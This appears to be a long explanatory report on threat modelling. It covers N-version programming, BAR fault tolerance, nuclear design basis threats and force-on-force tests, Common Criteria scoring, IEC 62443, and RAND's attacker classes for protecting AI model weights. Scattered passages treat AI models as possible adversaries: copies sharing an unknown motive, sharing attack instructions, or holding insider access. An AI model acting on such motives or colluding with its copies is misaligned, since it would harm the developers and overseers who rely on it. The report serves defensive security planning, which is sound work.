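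Some of the students made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, they measured the angle between them and looked only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The specification did not cause this mistake. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone go wrong in the same places. Common mistakes may also be more likely to go undetected in testing.

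Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA, objected that the students had used a casual process and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own study of six programs, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, by a group led by David Eckhardt at NASA. It used 20 programs written by a method much like the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

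Voting still helps, even though the evidence against independence is strong. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and groups of three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on only about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of roughly 40. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small application and might not extend to others.

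Testing cannot easily establish that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. Aviation regulators generally allow critical systems no more than one failure in a billion hours, and a single machine would take about 114,000 years to run that long. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

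Language models have since made N-version programming much cheaper, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started to experiment with writing many versions of a program. Knight and Leveson's results are a reason to check whether those versions fail on the same inputs, particularly if the same model wrote them all.

### Different assumptions for different participants

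For some groups, a designer can't assume either that the number of rule-breakers is limited or that everyone is selfish. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, considered students in a dormitory who store backups of each other's files. Any of them could save disk space or bandwidth by doing less than their share, so a designer can't assume that fewer than a third will break the rules. But a system designed only for selfish participants could fail if one computer broke and behaved in ways that benefited nobody.

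Aiyer and colleagues model three kinds of participant at once. Byzantine machines may do anything, altruistic ones follow the rules even at a cost to themselves, and rational ones deviate only if it increases their net benefit. The model limits the number of Byzantine machines but allows any number of rational ones. Aiyer and colleagues didn't rely on any altruists, so their system had to make honest behaviour worthwhile for every machine that wasn't Byzantine.

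They did this largely by removing opportunities to gain from cheating. At one step, a machine must either pass on a command or report that it never received one. If the report were shorter, a selfish machine could save bandwidth by lying, so they made the report as long as the longest possible command. A machine that withholds an expected message also gets no further messages from the machine waiting for it.

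The mixed model requires 3f + 2 machines, so a group needs five to tolerate one Byzantine member. The extra machine is necessary because a machine that proposes a command benefits from its adoption, so the others must decide without the proposer if the proposal is delayed. The overhead was modest in the prototype, which backed up 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes and could recover the data after three of them failed.

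These savings depend on knowing what the rational participants want. Aiyer and colleagues assumed that every rational participant valued the backup service far more than what they gave up to use it, and that a trusted authority controlled who could join. They counted any participant who colluded or had unknown motives as Byzantine. A designer who is unsure about motives therefore has to increase f, and the guarantee no longer holds once f reaches a third of the group. If the participants are copies of one AI model, they may all share the motive the designer is unsure about.

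## How do nuclear regulators decide which attackers a site must defeat?

Nuclear regulators also have to plan for attackers whose motives and numbers they can't observe. Their design basis threat describes the attackers they have chosen, and the owner of a nuclear power plant has to build defences against those attackers, but not against stronger ones.

Many governments follow the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance, although it isn't binding. The agency's current method for writing a design basis threat is in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021).

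### From intelligence reports to a written threat

A government starts by collecting information about anyone who might attack a nuclear site. It draws on intelligence agencies, police, customs, site operators and public sources. It also looks at attacks on other infrastructure for comparison. Analysts then assess whether each source is trustworthy and has the technical knowledge to be right. The IAEA wants them to consider credible capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated, because defences built only for known threats may fail against later ones.

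Next, they describe each potential adversary using about twenty attributes. The list covers capability, knowledge, access, numbers and intent in more detail than most adversary models do. It includes whether the attackers would risk their own lives, where their money comes from and whether local sympathisers would help them.

The analysts then screen out adversaries who couldn't cause unacceptable radiological consequences, and those who could but have neither the motive nor the intention. They are not allowed to drop an adversary just because the site's existing defences would stop it. If they did, an operator might later remove a defence because no threat on the list required it, and the adversary could then succeed. The IAEA also urges caution about dropping a highly capable adversary who merely seems to lack motivation. Even where the potential consequences are lower, it suggests considering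 a design basis threat if a highly capable adversary's intention is unknown. A developer who is unsure of an AI model's aims is in a similar position.

The analysts sort the remaining adversaries into types, such as terrorists or criminals, and give each type a set of attributes that could realistically occur together. If they combined the largest group, the heaviest weapons and the best inside information from three different adversaries, they might describe an attacker who doesn't exist.

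Officials wait until this point to adjust the description for policy reasons. They tend to assume a more capable attacker if they want to be cautious, maintain public confidence or reassure neighbouring countries, and may assume a less capable one after weighing costs against benefits. For a new site, a government may choose a stronger attacker than current evidence supports, because adding protection later can cost more. Officials then tailor the description to particular sites and consult those affected, and one authority takes responsibility for the final text. The description might be reviewed every 12 to 18 months, or sooner if an event changes the threat.

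For less dangerous materials, a government may write a representative threat statement instead of a design basis threat. Officials follow much the same steps, but less rigorously and without tailoring the result to individual sites. A regulator gives a design basis threat to the operator, who designs defences against it for the regulator to evaluate. With a representative threat statement, the regulator usually works out the likely attacks itself and tells operators which security measures to install. Operators then need less expertise, but the measures may not suit the site as well.

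### What the American rule makes public

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979. *Threat Assessment*, a page on the NRC's website, describes a review every 12 months. The public version of the design basis threats is in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, *Purpose and scope* (eCFR, the government's online text, as of July 2026).

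The attackers in the rule are dedicated, have military training and are willing to kill or be killed. They know enough to find the equipment or locations that matter for an attack. They may arrive in one or more groups, through one or more entrances, and use force, stealth or deception. They have hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy, explosives, incapacitating agents, and vehicles for land and water. An insider may give them information or actively help, for example by disabling alarms or joining the attack. The rule separately lists an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack.

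One version of the threat covers radiological sabotage, and the other covers theft of material usable in a nuclear weapon. The sabotage version generally applies to power reactors, while both apply to the fuel plants that handle such material (NRC, 2007).

The two published versions are almost identical, but the NRC requires sites with weapons-usable material to withstand a stronger threat, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. NRC officials reasoned that the theft of such material could do much more harm than sabotage. Thieves would also have to get past the defences on the way in and on the way out, while saboteurs willing to die only have to get in. The differences between the two versions must lie mainly in the details that the NRC withholds.

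The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps secret some details of the attackers a site must defeat, including how many there are, the size of their bombs and exactly which weapons they have. The secrecy is meant to avoid helping anyone planning an attack, but it also prevents the public from judging how demanding the standard is.

In the 1990s, Nuclear Engineering International reported, plants had to withstand a single team of three attackers, with an insider who gave them information but didn't take part. The conventional wisdom of the 1970s was that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy and that terrorists would not die for their cause. The attacks of 11 September 2001, by nineteen hijackers in four teams, proved both assumptions wrong. In April 2003 the NRC strengthened the threat that plants had to defend against, and in 2007 it updated its public rule. World Nuclear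 News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the new rule added attackers willing to die and covered attacks by land, water and internet, but not by air.

### Did intelligence or affordability set the threat?

The 2003 revision led to a dispute over whether the NRC had based its description of terrorists on intelligence or on what private guards could be expected to defeat. GAO investigated how the NRC made its decision.

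The NRC's threat analysts started with intelligence about attacks around the world. For each weapon or tactic, they considered which groups had used it, how often, in what kind of country and against what kind of target. They decided against assuming an even larger number of attackers because the authorities would be more likely to detect a bigger cell before it struck. The intelligence and law enforcement officials GAO interviewed had no information that contradicted the analysts, but they pointed out that there was little intelligence about threats to nuclear plants.

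In January 2003, while the analysts were still working, the NRC sent a draft to the industry and other interested parties. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to an insider who would take part violently. It argued that such a large bomb was unlikely and that some sites didn't have enough land to keep one at a safe distance. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. If those figures applied to all 65 sites, the initial cost would have been $65 million to $455 million. The institute put the industry's total spending on security improvements since September 2001 at more than $1.2 billion.

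The analysts then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped some of the weapons the institute opposed. The commissioners who head the NRC made further changes.

| Part of the threat | Analysts' final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Increase it to fall within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Increase its size, but by less than in the January draft | Accepted |
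| Weapons | Expand the list, without some that the industry opposed | Removed two more |
| Equipment and explosives carried | Set a maximum weight that lets attackers move quickly | Reduced the weight |
| Inside help | Active or passive | Accepted, but sites can reduce the likelihood of active help through checks on staff |

The analysts had strong evidence for the two weapons that the commissioners removed. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other was readily available and had appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner considered them typical of an "enemy of the United States". Plants have not had to defend against such enemies since 1967, when the NRC's predecessor feared a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. Another commissioner agreed that terrorists had become more likely to use the weapons, but wanted staff to assess whether private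 guards could reasonably defend against them.

GAO found the process generally logical and accepted that the commissioners could consider what was reasonable for private guards. But the NRC had consulted the industry while the analysts were still assessing the intelligence, which created the appearance of industry influence on their assessment, though GAO did not conclude that the industry had dictated the threat. The commissioners also had no explicit criteria for what was reasonable.

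The NRC replied that its analysts had made the changes because of further analysis of the intelligence and of how reasonable the required defences were. It said it had deliberately overlapped analysis and industry consultation to act quickly after the September 11 attacks, and had since returned to consulting the industry after the analysis. It also said that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners, who had explained their decisions well enough in their voting record. GAO countered that, in that record, individual commissioners had used different criteria. In a follow-up, GAO reported that the NRC had later given another branch the job of doing the initial evaluation of the industry's comments.

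A comparison with the Department of Energy suggests that affordability did matter. The department also has sites where sabotage could release radiation, and it used similar intelligence to decide how many attackers to assume. But its design basis threat included several weapons that the NRC's did not, some of which the NRC's analysts had considered and then removed. Differences in the evidence are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

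The IAEA's method also lets officials lower the assumed threat because of cost, so the NRC was not unusual in considering cost. But under the IAEA's method, officials weigh costs after analysts have described the adversaries, and they record their reasons for excluding any of them. The NRC combined the two steps in 2003, so outsiders could not easily tell how much each had contributed to the result.

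In *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, a 2013 working paper from the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas, Kirkham and Kuperman argue that an owner's limited means should not affect how strong an attacker regulators assume. They want every site where terrorists could cause a catastrophe to be protected against the same threat, whether it holds a power reactor or nuclear weapons. They think the government doesn't know enough about the consequences of different attacks, or about which targets terrorists value most, to justify assuming different threats. If a private owner can't afford the necessary protection, they want the government to provide the rest.

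Department of Energy officials had defended assuming different threats at different sites by arguing that the theft or detonation of a nuclear weapon would be "orders of magnitude" worse than sabotage at a power plant. That is a good reason to protect weapons more heavily, but it doesn't explain why private reactors should be protected against a weaker attacker than comparable government sites. Kirkham and Kuperman's proposal would remove that inconsistency, but only if the government paid for the extra protection, and they say it often fails to do so.

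### Testing a site with mock attacks

The NRC also uses the design basis threat to test sites. In a force-on-force exercise, a trained team stages a mock attack, trying to reach and destroy enough equipment to cause a release of radiation while the plant's guards try to stop it. The attacking team is limited to the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat.

*The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) is a critical history of these exercises written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. By 1998, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. The attackers achieved a simulated meltdown at 27 of those 57, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. In 2005, Congress required the NRC to test each plant every three years. Results have improved greatly since the 1990s, but Lyman reports that 5 to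 10% of plants still fail each year.

GAO staff watched three of these inspections for the 2006 report. At one site, attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises. In two of them, guards left positions covering a breach in the perimeter once they had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat specified, although a real attack could involve more. The site's owner spent another $37 million on security over the next six months and passed a repeat inspection. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to withstand an attack essentially depended on how closely the attack resembled the design basis threat.

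The exercises also gave the guards advantages they would not have in a real attack. Attacks usually began soon after the start of an agreed period, and at one site an employee's gestures during a safety check may have revealed that evening's targets. An exercise ended when the guards stopped the attackers, so the inner defences often went untested.

Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that in April the commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028. NRC staff had recommended holding two exercises per inspection and letting owners choose to play a larger part in planning the scenarios. According to Nuclear News, the commissioners instead approved a single exercise that the owner runs while NRC staff observe.

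The NRC (2026) said in April that it would keep the authority to review and approve scenarios, and that plants must still meet its defence requirements. Lyman criticised the change in September, arguing that a similar industry proposal before the 2001 attacks had offered too many opportunities to tilt the exercise in the guards' favour. The NRC can limit how easy owners make the scenarios by withholding approval, but it has less control over how hard the mock attackers try.

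In June 2026, the NRC also proposed broader changes to its security rules. The proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), responds to a May 2025 executive order that told the agency to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings, and says security would remain adequate.

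UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) disagrees. According to UCS, the changes would let owners rely on local police instead of their own armed responders, and guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that would release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. However, UCS welcomed stricter theft protection for certain reactor fuels that could help terrorists build a weapon. If UCS is right about the sabotage standard, the NRC could weaken security without assuming a weaker attacker, by changing what counts as a successful defence.

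The proposal had probably not become final by late October. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a separate licensing rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order.

### Who is responsible for stronger attackers?

Under the IAEA's method, the government has primary responsibility for attackers who exceed the design basis threat, although the operator may still help to stop them or limit the damage. In 2003, the NRC's commissioners likewise considered attacks from the air mainly a federal responsibility. Plants still have some duties, such as a 2009 requirement that reactors have procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). But Kirkham and Kuperman warn that the government may not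 act even when it believes the threat is greater than the one it makes owners prepare for. In that case, nobody is protecting the site against the stronger attackers.

Regulators don't need evidence of a specific plot to require strong defences. NRC and intelligence officials told GAO that they knew of no current plan to attack a nuclear plant, although al Qaeda had considered such targets while planning the September 11 attacks. Estimates of the likelihood of nuclear terrorism vary too widely to be much help. Kirkham and Kuperman cite a sceptic who put the chance of a terrorist group acquiring a nuclear weapon far below one in a million, and a Harvard professor who put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on American soil within ten years at 50%.

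The case for strong defences therefore depends mainly on the possible consequences. In 2004, Lyman estimated that an attack on the Indian Point plant, 35 miles from New York City, could cause 44,000 deaths in the short term, 500,000 in the long term and $2 trillion in economic damage. On that estimate, a defence costing $2 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of such a disaster by

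$2 million / $2 trillion = one in a million,

even without counting the deaths. Most plants are not so close to such a large city, but if the damage were only a tenth as great, a reduction of one in 100,000 would still be enough.

Nobody can measure such small changes in probability, so the same calculation could justify defending against almost any attacker. Someone therefore has to decide how many attackers to assume and what weapons they have, and someone would have to make a similar choice for AI models. The IAEA's method gives one authority final responsibility for that decision, so plant owners know what they have to defend against, and auditors such as GAO know whom to question when the assumed attacker seems too weak.

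## How do security standards grade attackers, from amateurs to states?

The NRC has to describe attackers for only a few dozen sites, most of them power plants. Product certifiers and AI companies protect a much wider range of things, so they often pick an attacker from a ready-made scale. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, adds up points for the effort an attack takes. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, grades attackers in words such as "low" and "moderate". The research organisation RAND defines five classes of attacker by their staff, time and money, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state that spends $1 billion on one operation.

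### Adding up the difficulty of an attack

Common Criteria calls its score "attack potential." According to IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, in its guide for evaluators, the score covers all of the attacker's work, including finding the weakness and devising a way to exploit it. An evaluator rates the attack on five factors and adds up the points. IPA's guide describes an older edition, but its values fit the ranges that *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) gives for the current one.

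| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks, 4 for up to a month, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
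| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke items |

The total puts the attack into one of five bands. The product's buyers ask for one of seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. The level determines how closely the evaluator examines the design and how strong an attacker the product must resist. A product can pass with a known flaw if exploiting it takes more effort than that attacker could manage.

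| Points needed | Band | Levels at which a product with the flaw can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | EAL1 to EAL3 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | EAL1 to EAL4 |
| 20–24 | High | EAL1 to EAL5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All |

Suppose a company submits an electronic biscuit tin that opens only with the right code, and an office worker who is an expert on such locks wants to open it without the code. He needs three weeks, an ordinary laptop, a service manual that the company gives only to repair shops, and a few minutes alone in the office kitchen.

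| Factor | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| Total | Moderate | 14 |

With 14 points, the tin passes at EAL4. If somebody posts the service manual on the internet, the rating for knowledge drops from 3 to 0 and the total drops to 11. The tin would then fail at EAL4 but still pass at EAL3.

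Common Criteria gives products credit for keeping their design secret, though cryptographers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle don't rely on such secrecy. If a layman could exploit a flaw in a day with a laptop and unlimited access, but only after reading the company's most closely guarded documents, the attack would score 11 points, all for the knowledge of the product it requires. The product could still pass at EAL3.

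The result also depends on what the company says about the product. IPA explains that evaluators disregard a flaw if nobody could exploit it under the stated conditions of use. If the tin's documents say that it must stand in a locked room, the attack in the kitchen doesn't count. Evaluators also consider only the security functions that the product is supposed to provide. If the company promised only that the tin would keep strangers out, an attacker who jams the lock so that nobody can open it has not defeated the tin.

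Buyers may not hear about flaws that only stronger attackers could exploit. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from FMV, a Swedish defence agency that certifies products, requires evaluators to report remaining flaws only in the next band of attack potential above the one the product must resist. If a product must resist a Basic attacker, evaluators must report flaws that require Enhanced-Basic potential to exploit, but they need not report those that require Moderate potential or more.

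### Finding an attack and repeating it

The European Union uses a different table for smartcards, because one attacker's discovery can help many others. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, scores an attack once for identification and once for exploitation, then adds the two scores. Identification is the work of inventing the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another card, and evaluators assume that a different attacker does this using a full set of instructions from the first.

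An attack that takes just under a day scores 1 point for time in the identification phase but 3 in the exploitation phase. A card therefore rates better if an attack on it is slow to repeat than if the attack was only slow to discover. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, the exploitation phase earns no points, because the instructions can include the key.

ENISA calls it a worst-case assumption that attackers share instructions, since rival criminal groups may keep a profitable attack to themselves. The assumption may be more realistic for copies of an AI model, which have no obvious reason to compete and could share instructions if they can communicate.

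Whether a slow attack is still useful depends on the system around the card. ENISA gives the example of a card that has its own key and is deactivated within days of being reported lost. An attack that takes a week is then useless. But if the card holds a key for the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack specialists at the industry body GlobalPlatform, argues that evaluators now use the smartcard method on products it doesn't suit. The method concentrates on physical attacks, while the main worry for a phone or other connected device is a remote attack that spreads to many devices. It also largely leaves out attacks that combine several weaknesses. But connected devices often have individual keys and receive regular updates, so breaking one may do less damage than breaking a smartcard with a shared key.

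### Describing the attacker in words

IEC 62443 has no points or budgets. It grades attackers by their means, resources, skills and motivation.

| Security level | Kind of violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
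| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

A factory's owner can divide the plant into zones and set a separate target level for each, so a safety system can have stronger protection than the canteen's heating. The standards distinguish between the level the owner wants, the level the equipment can provide, and the level the finished system achieves. An owner who buys level 3 equipment but configures it badly doesn't have a level 3 system.

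The words are easy to understand but leave a lot to judgement, because two engineers may disagree about what an attacker could do with "moderate resources". Unlike the Common Criteria points, the scale includes motivation. But motivation rises with skill and resources, as in the Sandia threat matrix, so no level fits a very capable AI model with no particular wish to cause harm. Level 1 is unusual in covering accidents, so an owner can protect against a careless employee without first deciding whether to call him an adversary.

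### Five classes of attacker, from amateurs to states

RAND developed its scale for the theft of model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training that encode its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the training cost and can use the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. They need only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its structure, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

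RAND calls its five classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each describes the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
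| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure or, for the insider, authorised access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

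The budgets understate what a state can do. Spread over 100 people for a year, OC4's $10 million comes to $100,000 each, which would leave little for anything but salaries. RAND explains that states develop reusable tools, so one more operation costs them much less than building everything from scratch. An estimate of a newcomer's costs is therefore a poor guide to whether a state could afford to break in.

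According to RAND, the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they consider most important. To indicate scale, RAND cites a newspaper report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state operations they knew about never became public. Estimates of states' abilities based on published incidents will therefore tend to be too low.

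Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A company can reach SL1 largely by using modern cloud services and standard security products. SL2 requires it to apply the industry's best practices everywhere. From SL3, it must assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, and greatly reduce the ways to reach the weights. At SL4, it can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. At SL5, it must keep all weights on a completely isolated network, except for those in production use.

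RAND also requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, the benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently, so eight layers add little if one administrator can switch them all off.

RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. It said in 2024 that nobody could yet build one, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for an SL5 facility, which would have limited connectivity and fixed software in exchange for stronger protection.

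### How RAND estimated what each class can do

To decide which defences belong at each level, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. They estimated how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND then showed the experts its tentative scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate them.

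A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means more than 80%. RAND published scores for all 38 methods, including these:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or gaining their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
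| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take several more steps. The estimate also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to use the method, given its costs and risks, which is why even the most powerful states score only 2 for a military takeover.

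RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it counters. This rule can make a frequent threat look negligible. A method with a 10% chance of success scores 1, but if ten attackers try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

RAND acknowledges that many attempts raise the overall chance that an attack succeeds, and it adjusted the levels after further discussions with experts. But an AI company is more likely to face ten amateurs than ten top-priority state operations, so the scores for the weakest attackers may need the largest correction.

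The scores summarise expert opinion, and RAND describes each as a conceptual "center of mass" rather than an average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker couldn't use a method it had already used. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, the state-level classes. Some thought the SL3 defences would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

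### Protecting ideas instead of weights

In July 2026, RAND applied the same five classes to the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 attack vectors, most of which also apply to weights. Six are specific to insights, including looking over someone's shoulder and getting information from former employees.

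An insight is harder to protect than model weights because it may be small enough to explain in a conversation. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a company can watch for large transfers of data, but that won't stop a researcher from describing a new training method at a party. The 20 experts consulted for the report considered several attack methods feasible even for OC1, because they rely more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. A company could spend heavily on protecting an insight from states and still lose it to an amateur who found a badly configured server.

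Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels to match the five classes of attacker. The first two mostly require good ordinary practice. Level 3 adds formal compartments, so employees see only the research they need. By level 4, the company has to restrict employees' travel and remote work, and keep visitors' phones and other outside devices out of secure research areas. These measures may slow the research, and the company has to weigh that against the value of the secret.

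The report lets the company decide which attackers to defend against, whereas a design basis threat gives plant owners no such choice. It lists the measures a company would probably need if it wanted to protect a particular insight from a particular class of attacker. A company might, for example, choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thought attackers were more likely to go after the weights. People who disagree about the threat can still agree on what a given level of protection requires, but a company can follow the framework perfectly and still have chosen too weak an attacker.

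### When the same score describes different attackers

All three scales make people state assumptions they might otherwise leave vague. Someone who doubts the biscuit tin's rating can dispute the three weeks or the service manual. Under ENISA's rules, evaluators must justify each value, the developer can challenge it, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. RAND's classes let a government and an AI company discuss the same attacker without disclosing everything they know about real attackers.

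Adding up points, however, assumes that more of one factor can make up for less of another. IPA gives the example of an expert who modifies a tool from the internet and succeeds within two weeks. This scores 2 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment, or 12. A layman who needs two weeks and no special equipment, but has great difficulty getting to the product, also scores 12, with 2 for time and 10 for access. The first attack suits a skilled outsider and the second would be easy for a cleaner who is alone with the product every night, but a manager who looks only at the total can't tell which of them to worry about.

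Small differences in judgement can also change the verdict. If the evaluator in IPA's example decided that the expert needed fifteen days instead of fourteen, time would score 4 instead of 2, the total would rise from 12 to 14, and the product would pass at EAL4 instead of failing. Nobody can estimate attack times that precisely, particularly since evaluators often have to extrapolate. ENISA notes that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a smartcard, though the scale gives extra points to attacks that would take more than four months.

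RAND combines funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into one scale, and each class includes all the capacities of the classes below it. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification. The difficulty is clearest with insiders, whom RAND put in OC3 although they have much less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, because protecting against either takes a similar investment. SL3 therefore has to include defences against both. Anyone using the scale for an AI model would face the same problem, since a model working inside a company may have an insider's access and an expert's knowledge but no money.

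### What cheap AI labour does to the scales

In its classes, RAND also assumes that skilled work costs about what people charge for it. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker could buy a day of expert-level work from an AI model for $10. An amateur's $1,000 would then pay for 100 days of expert-level work, instead of the several days of limited expertise in the definition of OC1. A crime syndicate's $1 million would pay for 100,000 days, or 400 years at 250 working days a year. That is four times as much work as the 100 people in an OC4 operation do in a year.

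Cheap AI labour would help the syndicate most with digital attacks, so it might belong in OC4 for exploiting software flaws and OC3 for almost everything else. It would still need people to get an agent hired or break into a building, and unlike a state, it couldn't offer its members legal protection or intercept a country's communications. RAND advises readers to adapt its classes to the attackers they have in mind, and it marked social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific methods as likely to change very rapidly.

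Common Criteria scores would change just as unevenly. If advice from an AI model let a layman open the biscuit tin, the points for expertise would fall from 6 to 0 and the total from 14 to 8, so the tin would fail at every level. If the model also cut the time from three weeks to a few days, the total would be 5. Products whose points come mainly from difficult access would lose much less. An evaluator would also have to decide how to classify the model's help. If a widely available model counted as standard equipment, it would add no points, however much expertise it contained.

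### How quickly can the scales change?

The general Common Criteria method changes slowly. The 2022 edition was the first major revision since 2017, and *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* has since corrected errors and inconsistencies. O'Donoghue's group is working on a rating method better suited to software. In May 2026 he listed AI agents as a "new topic" under the time needed to find a flaw and build an attack, but did not propose how many points they should take off.

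Scores can fall without a new edition of the standard. When evaluators assess a product made of already certified parts, Common Criteria (2022) generally lets them skip flaws that were public before the earlier evaluations. They must reconsider such a flaw if it has clearly become much easier to exploit, for example because of new technology. A capable AI model could be a reason to reconsider many of these flaws, but only if an evaluator notices that they have become easier to exploit.

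The smartcard rules also account for attacks getting easier over time. The work of inventing a new type of attack counts towards the score only until a date set by the certification body. After that, evaluators treat the invention as available to everybody, and similar cards get no more points for it. Technical specialists from industry and government also revise the document. A group of national certification authorities endorsed the second version in March 2025, but the European Commission had to adopt it before it could become binding.

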